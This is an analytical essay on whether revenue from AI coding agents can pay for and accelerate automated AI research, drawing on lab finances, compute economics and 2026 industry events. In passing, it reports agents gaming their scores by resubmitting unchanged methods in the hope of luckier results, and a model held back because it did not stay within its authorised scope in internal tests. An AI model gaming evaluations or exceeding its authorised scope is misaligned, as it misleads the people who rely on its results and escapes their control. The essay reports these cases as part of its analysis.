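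Training a model on a lab's research records should work well for quick experiments, since five agents working in half-hour runs can produce about 150 scored methods in two days. But if a research direction takes a team six months, even fifty teams produce only 100 outcomes a year. A lab also never learns how the ideas it rejected would have turned out, so a model trained on its records could have the same blind spots.

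Scale is another difficulty. Experiments on small models take little compute, so an AI could learn very accurately which ideas work on them and still be wrong about which ideas work on large models.

Some research also has no reliable score. Bowkis and colleagues, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), worry about errors that neither people nor agents notice. Their example is a safety case that looks convincing but contains a critical mistake, leaving a lab confident in a model that is unsafe. If the lab used reviewers' approval to train a model to do such research, it would reward work that looks right to them, and the model might learn their mistakes as well as their taste.

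AI reviewers could provide a signal instead. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, they spotted many of the real faults in two papers. But both papers were poor, so the study can't show whether the reviewers recognise good research or just reject everything.

### Trying more ideas instead of better ones

Another reply is that taste is less necessary when each attempt takes few resources. Anthropic suggests that agents might make up for a lack of taste by trying so many ideas that they find by brute force what a very good researcher would have found by judgement. Wen and colleagues wonder whether research needs taste at all or just diversity, and note that some elegant-sounding ideas may do worse than simple ones.

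Trying more ideas raises the chance that at least one works. If each idea independently has a probability p of working, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ for n ideas. For example, a researcher's ideas might work 10% of the time and agents' ideas 1% of the time, and both would face a test that passes every good idea but also 5% of bad ones.

| | Ideas that work 10% of the time | Ideas that work 1% of the time |
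|---|---|---|
| Attempts for a 90% chance of a success | 22 | 230 |
| Real successes expected | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| False successes expected | 1.0 | 11.4 |
| Time at half an hour per attempt, one after another | 11 hours | 115 hours |
| Time at three days per attempt, one after another | 66 days | 690 days |

Because the agents have poor taste, they need many attempts. If each attempt takes half an hour, together they take a few days on one chip, which hardly matters. If each takes three days on a large cluster, the same number of attempts would take nearly two years, or a great many more chips. More attempts can therefore make up for poor taste only when experiments are short and need little compute. Chen and colleagues expect the same difficulty in their own field, because some faults may appear only when a model works for days at a time.

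False successes are a less obvious problem. About two in three apparent successes are real with the better ideas, but only about one in six with the worse ones, and someone has to work out which. Agents can add to the problem by exploiting random variation in scores. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. A fresh test can weed out most false successes, but only if it takes few resources to run.

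The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent. Agents tend to have the same ideas, and a thousand variations on one idea are worth far fewer than a thousand independent attempts. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, 98% of the methods for correcting a model's tendency to agree with users' false beliefs trained the model on its own better answers. In the weak-to-strong experiment, agents that started without assigned directions quickly settled on a few approaches and made less progress.

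Agents with similar ideas still made progress in some cases, though. Chen and colleagues found no link between how varied the agents' ideas were and how much their scores improved. When they made agents propose more novel methods, the results were much better on one fault and worse on another. Small changes to a standard method may be enough when the literature already contains a good one, which was probably true of these well-studied faults.

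### How much progress has depended on taste

Perhaps taste matters less than researchers think. Anthropic argues that paradigm-shifting ideas such as the transformer (the design behind today's language models) arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Genewein and colleagues likewise attribute past gains in algorithmic efficiency largely to many small changes that add up.

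They also estimate what has driven the growth of effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as extra chips. Each year, hardware has improved about 1.5 times, spending on it has grown 2.5 times, and algorithms have needed about a third as much computing as the year before for the same result. Together, these gains multiply effective computing power by roughly 11 a year (1.5 × 2.5 × 3). Algorithms account for about 45% of that growth on a logarithmic scale. Genewein and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms improve six times a year, which would raise their share to about 58%.

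So a large part of the growth came from buying more and better chips. That is evidence against the idea that progress depends mostly on brilliant researchers, but it gives premise 3 little support, because a coding agent can't buy chips. The case for premise 3 rests on the part of the growth that came from better algorithms, where agents can help build and test the small changes.

Small changes still require judgement, because someone has to decide which ones go into a training run that takes months. Kirgis and colleagues admit they don't know how much frontier development depends on open-ended research and how much on improving a known score.

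Small changes may also run out. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models a research paradigm with limited room for improvement. In the reference case, research productivity is proportional to (1 − x)², where x is the fraction of that room already used. Halfway through, the same effort achieves a quarter as much as at the start, and at 90% it achieves a hundredth. These numbers are assumptions, but they illustrate how progress driven by engineering could be fast for years and then stall until somebody had a new idea. Anthropic accepts that scaling up current methods might never produce good judgement, but thinks a stall is unlikely.

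### A few people steering many agents

A lab doesn't have to automate research taste if a few good researchers can direct thousands of agents. Anthropic also argues that even if Claude never develops good taste, people could spend most of their time setting directions while Claude does the rest, and each person would direct far more work than before.

A little human steering may be enough. In the weak-to-strong experiment, people gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. Agents with these starting points closed nearly the whole gap, while agents without them still scored almost three times the human baseline. But prescribing a workflow made the agents perform worse.

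Chen and colleagues found no such benefit. In their experiment, 30 runs that each began from a researcher's idea had similar results to 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. They used a newer model and started all their agents with a shared survey of the literature, and either might explain why the two experiments had different results. In both experiments, though, people used most of their taste in choosing the problem and building the score, and neither experiment tested agents without that human input.

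The difficulty comes when results arrive faster than people can judge them. Burtsev uses the term operational closure for the fraction of AI's potential contribution that passes evaluation and ends up in the next system. This fraction can be high even with many people involved, as long as they evaluate results efficiently, but it can fall as the volume rises. Suppose a senior researcher can properly assess 20 results a week. Ten can keep up with agents that produce 200. If the agents produce 2,000, the lab needs 90 more people with good taste, or it must leave most results unread. Anthropic already has far more new ideas, tools and simulations than it can pursue.

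Agents can make their work easier or harder to judge. One of Kirgis and colleagues' reviewers struggled to tell what an agent had done because its paper was so dense and hedged. Chen and colleagues required each agent to write a short paper describing its method before it saw any results, and a separate AI system checked the description against the code. This makes a result quicker to understand and stops the agent from inventing a rationale afterwards, but a reader still has to decide whether the result matters.

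People might also lose the judgement that the lab relies on. Chan and colleagues warn that as people do less of the research, they may lose the expertise needed to notice and fix problems. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." Researchers have traditionally learned which results to distrust by running experiments that went wrong, and newcomers who only direct agents will have fewer chances to learn this way.

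## What coding revenue buys, and the limit set by computing power

Even well-directed agents need chips to run on, and more chips to run the experiments they propose. Under premise 4, software customers' money pays for those chips, and research compute keeps growing along with revenue. Anthropic's accounts allow a rough test of this premise at one lab.

### Where a customer's dollar goes

Suppose the bank spends a dollar on Claude Code. Part of it pays for the chips and electricity Anthropic uses to run the model for the bank. If the bank bought access through a cloud company, that company keeps a cut. Anthropic can spend the rest on research chips, researchers' pay and its other expenses.

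Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculated the size of these pieces, partly from its own estimates. The table combines those figures with the operating losses in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss* (2026) and shows each per dollar of revenue.

| Anthropic's spending per dollar of revenue | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
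|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | $0.88 | $0.15 |
| Partner fees and marketing | $0.10 | $0.19 |
| Computing for training, research and internal use (at least) | $1.03 | $0.36 |
| Everything else (at most) | $0.83 | $0.34 |
| Total | $2.84 | $1.04 |

In the first half of 2025, Anthropic had two cents left from each dollar of revenue after serving its customers and paying for partners and marketing. It spent more than a dollar on research computing for every dollar of revenue, so investors were paying for nearly all of that computing. A year later, it had 66 cents left and spent at least 36 on research computing. Revenue from customers could now cover that computing, although staff and other costs still pushed total spending slightly above revenue.

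These are averages across all customers, because the accounts do not give costs by product. A developer who pays a fixed subscription and runs agents all day may cost far more to serve than 15 cents for each dollar they pay. The average was low partly because Anthropic did not have enough chips to serve everyone who wanted to buy.

Such low serving costs strengthen the weak form of premise 1 for a lab the size of Anthropic in 2025. Claude Code may have been earning $14.5 billion a year by October 2026. At these rates, about $9.6 billion of that would be left after serving costs, partner fees and marketing, which is more than Anthropic's entire computing bill for 2025. But low serving costs also mean that most of Anthropic's spending would remain if its other customers left. At the third quarter's adjusted margin of 15%, coding customers would have to supply about 82% of revenue to cover the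 company's costs on their own.

Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, or 55% of its $16.3 billion revenue, according to press reports. Observer put the share at 48% for the quarter to June, which implies about 72% for the quarter before. Both reported figures include computing for research, so neither measures the cost of serving customers alone.

The ratio fell because Anthropic had bought capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so when demand jumped in the spring, revenue rose much faster than the cost of the chips. The ratio then climbed to 58% in the September quarter, when Anthropic ran short of capacity and rented more at short notice. This short-term capacity cost $5.0 billion, about half of the quarter's computing bill, and Anthropic said it was significantly more expensive than capacity under its multi-year contracts.

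Between the June and September quarters, Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion and its computing costs rose by about $4.3 billion, or about 80 cents for each additional dollar of revenue. Some of that extra computing was for research. Over the same period, Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. The loss included $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Without those charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, so computing costs had reduced its surplus but not eliminated it.

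### Whether customers or investors paid

On June 30, 2026, Anthropic still held $131.7 billion of the $141.1 billion it had raised, which thezvi took to mean that it had spent very little. Customers had paid it about $21 billion by then, so their payments seem to have covered roughly 70% of its cash spending since it began selling Claude.

Most of that money came late. Investors funded the research in 2025, when computing alone cost more than customers paid. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used, although NDTV Profit notes that part of this came from the timing of customers' payments and suppliers' bills.

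Anthropic's large cash balance doesn't show that it could have done without investors. It had completed a funding round in May, so some of the money had only just arrived. The cash also earned more than $1 billion in interest in six months, according to Muppidi and Hirsch in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*. And Anthropic pays its staff partly in shares, which uses no cash but gives them part of the company.

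Most of Anthropic's bills are still to come. By November 10, it had signed purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. About half of this is due before the end of 2030, based on slightly earlier figures in The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). Observer puts the payments due in the year to September 2027 at $70.7 billion, more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter pace.

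Anthropic would need about $129 billion in revenue that year to make those payments while keeping computing at 55% of revenue. It held $131.9 billion at the end of September, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). With no revenue, that would cover less than two years of payments at that rate. Investors' money probably helped Anthropic sign these contracts, because suppliers would have been reluctant to commit so much capacity to a company with little in the bank.

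Anthropic can't easily get out of most of the contracts. It owes Amazon at least $110 billion through April 2036 and Google about $121 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity. The largest exception is a deal with SpaceXAI for up to $120.5 billion, which either side can cancel on 90 days' notice from early 2027.

Some of the suppliers are also investors. Amazon has agreed to provide up to $15 billion in financing, and Anthropic is a major customer of its cloud and chip businesses, according to TheWrap's *Anthropic Reveals $80.7 Billion Loss, $16.3 Billion in Revenue in IPO Filing* (2026). Under the November 10 terms of its share sale, Anthropic also planned to raise $26 billion from partners including Broadcom, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft. A supplier might finance a lab that is losing money to keep selling it computing power, so research compute could grow for a while even if coding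 revenue didn't cover it.

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the budgets of labs across the industry depend largely on investors' expectations rather than on current revenue. Anthropic looks like an exception in cash terms in 2026, but its fast-growing revenue is presumably a large part of why investors expect so much.

### Competition for the same chips

Anthropic manages its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", and CNN Chile reports that the company sends capacity wherever it will be most productive. Anthropic said that customers consistently wanted more than it could supply. Using computing for research therefore reduces the amount it can sell.

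Those sales could bring in far more than the computing costs. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.38 billion on serving customers and earned $16.29 billion, or almost $7 for each dollar spent. If enough customers had been waiting to buy at the same prices, moving $1 billion of computing from research to customers would have brought in nearly $7 billion. That is an upper limit, because nobody outside Anthropic knows how many customers were waiting or whether the research chips were suited to serving them.

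Even so, Anthropic used at least 66% of its computing power for training, research and its own staff. Spending on that computing was about five times as high as a year earlier, while revenue was 14 times as high. Research compute therefore grew a great deal even as customers took much more capacity, which premise 4 requires. Computing power may have grown at a different rate from spending, since prices per unit change.

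Agents that work for the lab's own staff also need chips. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. The effect on other research depends heavily on the starting share. A rise from 0.01% to 1% would hardly matter, but a rise from 0.2% to 20% would leave far fewer chips for experiments.

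Suppose a lab has 100 racks of chips. It uses 30 to serve customers and 70 for research, with 10 of those running internal agents and 60 on training and experiments. If a popular new model raises customer demand by half and the lab meets all of it, customers take 45 racks and research is left with 55, just when revenue is growing fastest. The lab can order more racks, but they may take a year or more to arrive. Until then, it must turn customers away, slow its research or pay high short-term prices, as Anthropic did in the third quarter.

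Before labs made heavy use of internal agents, experiments took most of the research compute. Epoch AI estimated that 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to the final training runs of released models and 90% went to experiments, meaning training that did not directly shape a released model. Cunningham and colleagues cite similar estimates for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of openly documented models.

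Anthropic's accounts are more recent but divide computing only between customers and everything else, so they don't show whether experiments still use the most computing. If experiments do, a lab that needs chips for more agents will probably have to take many of those chips from experiments, including ones the agents would run.

### How far labour can replace compute

A lab with plenty of agents and few chips could try to get more out of each experiment. Agents might design it more carefully, or work out from several small runs what a large one would show. Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a production function, a formula for how much output a given mix of inputs yields. A common one is

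Y = (aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

Here Y is research output, K is research compute and L is research labour by people or agents. The weight a sets how much compute matters relative to labour. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one can replace the other. When σ is close to zero, a lab needs compute and labour in nearly fixed proportions, as a haulage firm needs one driver per lorry. When σ is above 1, extra labour can make up for a shortage of compute fairly well.

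Suppose compute and labour have equal weight and both start at 1, so output is also 1. Agents then raise labour to 10. When σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and output becomes 1/(0.5/1 + 0.5/10) = 1/0.55, or about 1.8. The table repeats the calculation for other values of σ. It also shows what happens if the agents take a fifth of the chips that experiments were using, and if the lab doubles its research compute instead.

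| σ | Ten times the labour, same compute | Ten times the labour, a fifth less compute | Ten times the labour, twice the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 5.2 |

If σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, is 0.5, even unlimited labour could only double output while compute stays fixed. If a lab multiplies its labour by ten, also doubling its compute raises output by a further 83% when σ is 0.5, but by only 21% when σ is 2. Revenue to buy chips therefore helps a lab more when labour is a poor substitute for compute. When σ is near zero, agents that use up chips needed for experiments slow research down.

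### Two estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025) made the only direct attempt in this literature to estimate σ from frontier labs' spending, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They assembled 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. For each lab and year, they estimated staff numbers, average pay, research compute and chip rental prices.

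Whitfill and Wu estimated σ by comparing changes in relative prices with changes in labs' compute per employee. Suppose wages double relative to the price of compute. A lab that minimises its costs will raise its compute per employee by about 40% if σ is 0.5, and will quadruple it if σ is 2.

In their baseline model, compute is measured as a quantity of calculation. This gives a σ of 2.58, which means labour can easily replace compute. If labour and compute had equal weights, ten times the labour would yield about 4.6 times the research output.

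The alternative model is based on how many experiments a lab can run at close to the size of its best models. A lab with ten times the compute can run no more of these experiments if its best model also takes ten times as much compute to train. This model gives an estimated σ of −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra labour would achieve nothing without more experiments.

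The two models give different results because the price of the computing used in research falls relative to wages in one and rises in the other. Over the period, wages became a smaller share of labs' research spending. The baseline model uses the price of a unit of computation, which was falling fast relative to wages, so labs were switching to something that had become cheaper, as buyers do with a substitute. The alternative model uses the price of a near-frontier experiment, which rose because frontier models were growing faster than computation was getting cheaper. Labs still spent a larger share on experiments, which suggests that they had no good replacement.

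A serious weakness of both estimates is that Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Epoch AI's estimate for the same year puts experiments at nine times the final training runs, though it defines the categories differently. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't affect σ if the true ratio stayed constant. If the true ratio changed over time, both estimates could be wrong. The alternative model is especially vulnerable because assuming a constant ratio means assuming that the number of frontier experiments never changed.

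Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the models. The baseline has better data, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of frontier models should not have changed the estimate, and it changed it greatly. The data end before AI agents did much of the research.

The disagreement is therefore about whether small experiments can predict what works at large scale. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small runs, and that further research might improve this. But small experiments may become less informative as frontier models get larger. For example, one of the methods that worked best on small models for Wen and colleagues' agents brought almost no gain on a production model.

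Compute can also limit progress after the experiments are over. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that past algorithmic improvements helped large training runs much more than small ones. If that is inherent in good algorithms, a lab whose training compute stopped growing would eventually gain little from new algorithms. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because labs were always planning larger runs, and they might look for different ones if compute stopped growing.

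### Revenue inside the feedback loop

Better algorithms make better models, and better models help researchers find more algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether this loop is strong enough for AI progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They multiply three quantities, and the product has to exceed 1:

return to research × gain in research effort per unit of capability × gain in capability from better algorithms.

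They set the return to research at 1 because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. They set the last term at 6.5, which means that tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Progress can then sustain its own acceleration only if those seven points also triple research effort, an increase of about 15% per point.

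They estimate the actual gain at 9% per point, based on the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported, spread over the 16 points Claude's score had risen since Claude Code's release. At that rate, a year's improvement in algorithms would raise research effort about 1.9 times instead of the required three. AI would speed up research, but people and chips would still have to supply the rest of the growth.

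The fourfold gain is probably an overestimate, which would put the true figure below 9%. But an average since early 2025 may understate what each point adds now that agents do more of the work. The result also depends on the return to research. Chan and colleagues cite estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three fields of AI research. If those estimates apply here, the threshold would be about 13% at a return of 1.2 and about 8% at 1.9, and a true gain of 9% would be just enough at the higher return.

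That calculation leaves out revenue. In a fuller version of their model, better AI raises income, income pays for more compute, and more compute makes AI better still. The strength of all the loops combined then has to exceed 1, rather than that of the algorithm loop alone. For example, if the loops through income contributed 0.3, algorithms would have to contribute only 0.7, and the threshold would drop from 15% to about 11% per point. Cunningham and colleagues didn't estimate the real contribution, partly because loops through the wider economy are slower.

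Income in this model can mean a country's output or a single company's revenue. Cunningham and colleagues consider it obvious that the loop through a company's revenue is already operating, and they think it could speed up AI progress without much effect on the wider economy. Their view is very close to the argument's conclusion, though they don't single out coding customers.

The loop through one company's revenue works as described only if the company can buy more chips without driving up their price. Anthropic's third quarter gives reason to doubt this, because capacity at short notice was already expensive. The world's stock of AI computing grows about 3.3-fold a year, and a lab that wants to grow faster has to take capacity from others. Local opposition also stopped at least 20 data centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026, which no amount of coding revenue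 can quickly replace.

The method for combining loops comes from *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?*, a working paper by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, which Cunningham and colleagues date to April 2026. The method uses a matrix, a table of how strongly growth in each input contributes to growth in every other. Progress accelerates by itself when the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, which measures the loops' combined strength, is above 1.

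Suppose, as an invented example, that software feeds its own growth with a strength of 0.6, and that compute does the same through revenue. Neither could sustain an acceleration alone. But if each also feeds the other with a strength of 0.5, the dominant eigenvalue is 1.1, above the threshold of 1, and the two together can. Chan and colleagues report a related result from the working paper, that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle cause an explosion in AI progress even if some tasks remained hard to automate.

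In Burtsev's model, by contrast, more compute or spending speeds up progress but doesn't determine whether each improvement leads to a larger one. This is mainly because he treats spending as coming from outside the loop, as it would if a government paid for the chips. If better models bring in the money, as they do when coding customers spend more on a better agent, spending is part of the loop and can strengthen it.

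Burtsev also points out that money can't shorten every delay. Once research is moving fast, the time it takes to build and release each new model limits how quickly gains can compound. Revenue does less to shorten that time than to increase the number of experiments.

### Whether research depends on revenue

Coding revenue eases the compute limit, but with a delay. Labs can get cheaper chips through multi-year contracts, which they have to sign long before the revenue arrives. Getting computing power sooner is expensive, and serving a surge of new customers can take chips away from research before those customers have paid for new ones.

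σ determines how much research depends on that revenue, and its true value probably lies between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates. METR found that Anthropic's progress had accelerated without unusually fast growth in training compute, which is hard to explain if extra labour is useless without extra compute. But Anthropic's spending on research computing was also growing about fivefold a year, so this doesn't show what agents could achieve with a fixed supply of chips. If σ is well below 1, premise 3 depends on premise 4, because agents would soon stop speeding up research at a lab that couldn't afford more experiments.

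The money could in principle come from investors, suppliers or a rich parent company, but that has become much less realistic for Anthropic as its spending commitments have grown. They total almost seven times its cash and short-term investments. Understanding AI (2026) estimates that Anthropic's revenue must grow to hundreds of billions of dollars a year to recoup the cost. In 2025 Anthropic could pay for its research mostly with investors' money, but it can't meet these commitments that way unless it raises several times as much as it ever has.

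If customers cut their spending, research might not slow at first. Anthropic would still have to pay for most of its contracted chips, and it could run experiments on the ones customers no longer needed. Research compute could therefore rise for several quarters while revenue fell, until Anthropic ran short of money for the chips.

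## When selling software tools and automating research come apart

A lab's revenue can become separated from its research even without a drop in customers' spending. A lab might use its best model in-house without selling it, or stop training new models while it goes on selling old ones. It might also refuse to supply a customer that builds competing models, or work on improvements that customers want but researchers barely need. Labs did or threatened each of these in 2026.

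### Models that customers can't buy

In October, Amodei said Anthropic had planned to release its Mythos model in February 2026 but held it back for four months to build safeguards against misuse, according to a Russian news report, *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак* (2026). In his post on X, he wrote that Anthropic had likely given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" (quoted in *Same Song, New Ticker* on Tech Trenches, a critical developer blog).

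Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview before most customers could. By March, its researchers were estimating how much it raised their output. In April, Anthropic opened the model to about 50 organisations that build or maintain critical software, according to Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release*. In May, Mint's *Anthropic's over-autonomy problem* still put the number of outside testers at a few dozen.

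Anthropic's revenue run rate still more than doubled between February and April 6, reaching $30 billion, according to Mint's *How dangerous is Mythos, Anthropic’s new AI model?*, and it kept rising in May. The older models were evidently good enough for most customers. Anthropic was also short of chips, so it couldn't have served many more requests even if it had sold a better model.

Anthropic planned, however, to charge the selected organisations five times the price of Opus, its previous top model, after covering the first $100 million of their use. At that price, 50 buyers would bring in the same revenue as 250 Opus customers with similar usage. But Anthropic already had more than 1,000 customers each spending at a rate of at least $1 million a year, so restricted sales could replace only part of what a general release might earn.

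How long a lab can withhold a model depends mainly on its lead. Amodei said leading US labs are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A lab that is four months ahead can withhold its model for three months and still have the best product at release, but if it waits six, a rival sells something better for the last two. Businesses can easily switch, because OpenAI and Anthropic together take 86% of what US enterprises spend on direct access to models, according to a Menlo estimate that Observer cites.

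Anthropic's third quarter suggests that a lab which keeps its model off the market for longer than its lead lasts would see revenue growth slow within about three months, but not necessarily stop. Anthropic's revenue had more than doubled in the second quarter but grew only about 45% in the third. thezvi attributed much of the slowdown to customers' dislike of several Opus models at a time when OpenAI's Astra was impressive. The summer season may have contributed too, and Anthropic had cut its prices. The hold on Mythos had ended by then, so it wasn't the direct cause.

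Rivals' releases also weaken the safety reason for delaying a model, because withholding it protects fewer people once another company sells one with the same hacking skills. OpenAI also held back GPT-2 in 2019, calling it too dangerous to release, but released it later that year. Still, *Understanding AI* raised the possibility that labs will routinely keep their best models for internal use.

If that happened, research could continue at full speed while revenue grew more slowly. Musk similarly thought in September that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

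A lab's reason for withholding a model affects whether its research slows along with its sales. Anthropic feared what outsiders might do with Mythos, which was no reason to keep it from its own researchers. But Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. A model like that is risky inside the lab too, so withholding it can slow both research and revenue. The commercial gap seems to have been short, since OpenAI was selling a newer model, Sol 6.2, by early December, according to *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026).

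Anthropic has since begun selling its strongest models without giving every customer the same access. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which it released on November 9, are variants of one underlying model, but only vetted organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research can use Mythos. The difference may hardly matter to a bank that wants its payments program rewritten. This arrangement keeps most coding customers on a model close to the one that researchers use.

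### Pauses in training

A lab can also slow its research while its sales continue. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and Anthropic announced a pause of several weeks in its higher-risk training environments. OpenAI paused training of its latest models again in September. Anthropic's revenue still grew that quarter, because customers were paying for models it had already trained.

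That month, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for labs to improve their models more slowly. On November 30, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The delay of at least six weeks was meant to give the company time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights.

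*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the delay did not affect the Claude models already on sale. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to work such as alignment. The move could slow capability research for longer than the delay, since those employees may not return in January.

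Even in the worst case, losing six weeks would slow Anthropic only modestly. Suppose its models stopped improving for six weeks and then continued at METR's estimate of 1.9 times the earlier pace. Over a year, Anthropic would make about 1.7 years' worth of progress at the earlier pace (1.9 × 46/52), instead of 1.9. The real loss should be smaller, because researchers can still run experiments and improve existing models while pretraining is delayed.

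The delay would reduce revenue later, when the next model reaches customers six weeks late. Anthropic's run rate grew by about 14% in October. If all of that growth came from new models and every release came six weeks late, revenue on any given date would be about 18% lower than otherwise (1 − 1/1.14^1.5). This is an extreme case, since customers also find more uses for models they already have. The gap would close if Anthropic caught up with its original schedule.

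Competitors limit how long a lab can withhold a model or pause alone. For this reason, Amodei considers a six-week delay a substantial sacrifice, and Anthropic will extend it if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January. He also says Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Zvi replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the company sometimes makes such sacrifices and sometimes doesn't.

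Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check when pretraining starts. That makes the cost of the delay hard to measure, but the delay is probably real. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, but this is weak evidence that investors expected little lost revenue, because index funds also had to buy the stock that day.

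Anthropic has also promised not to use a new frontier model to make future models more capable for the first 14 days after training. Safety and security research is exempt. Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier lab to wait 60 to 90 days.

A waiting period slows research more when new models arrive more often. Suppose a lab trains four a year, and each makes research twice as fast as it would be without AI, while its predecessor makes it 1.8 times as fast. With a 14-day wait, researchers use the older model for 56 days a year, and their average speed-up falls only from 2.0 to 1.97. With a 90-day wait, they are almost always one model behind, and the average falls to 1.8. A law requiring the 90-day wait would therefore slow research by about 10% while in force, without directly reducing sales.

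### Customers that compete with the lab

Labs also try to stop customers from using their models to build competing ones. A common method is distillation, in which a rival sends a model many tasks, records the answers and trains its own model to imitate them. With a coding agent, the record can include which files the agent opened and how it corrected its mistakes, so the copy may learn how the agent works as well as the code it produces.

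Musk admitted under oath that his company xAI had done this with OpenAI's models, which violated OpenAI's terms of service. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* points out that xAI has similar terms. Terms like these restrict how labs can sell to other AI developers, the customers whose work most resembles a lab's research.

An ordinary software customer can become one of those developers, as Cursor did. Besides building its own coding model, it helped train xAI's Grok models, according to UA.News' *Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models*. SpaceX, which had already absorbed xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on August 14, 2026.

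Two weeks later, OpenAI told SpaceX that it would stop supplying Cursor on November 12, saying it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms. OpenAI's contract gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership, and it chose the longest notice period allowed. Until then, OpenAI would keep its existing models in Cursor but provide no new ones.

Little revenue seems to have been at risk on either side. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* reports that Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said OpenAI's models served 5% of Cursor's customers. Those customers may have spent more or less than average, and they could have kept using OpenAI's models in the editor by paying OpenAI directly at standard prices.

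On November 12, the day it was due to cut Cursor off, OpenAI extended the deadline. On December 2 it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed the editor Grok Build. Grok Build now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, and the agreement has stronger protections governing how SpaceX can use the models and their outputs. Neither company disclosed the financial terms, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*.

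The dispute therefore delayed some sales of new models for about three months and gave OpenAI no obvious reason to slow its research. A permanent ban would have cost OpenAI some revenue, though it might have recovered part of that through direct sales or Codex. The larger risk of selling to a rival is that the sale speeds up the rival's research as well as the lab's own.

Anthropic judged that risk differently. Its co-founder Tom Brown promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor after OpenAI announced the cut-off. Amodei later said that distillation was not a serious commercial threat to Anthropic, and that he worried more about a copied model having dangerous abilities without the safeguards. Anthropic may also have wanted to stay on good terms with SpaceX, a rival that rents it computing capacity, since cutting SpaceX off could slow Anthropic's own research.

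### Improvements that help research less

The gap between customers and researchers can also grow without a ban or a pause. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium on March 4, 2026, and reversed the change on April 7. At lower effort, a model generally reasons less before it acts, which makes it faster and cheaper to run. The blogger, who uses coding agents every day, complained that newer models were often worse at his work and argued that this could happen while Anthropic's internal progress doubled.

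That is one dissatisfied customer's account, and users could still choose a higher setting. But in the same weeks, many of Anthropic's researchers were using Mythos Preview, a much stronger tool than the one most customers had. Anthropic's revenue kept growing anyway, so customers may keep paying for a product that is fast and cheap enough, even when researchers would gladly wait longer for a better answer.

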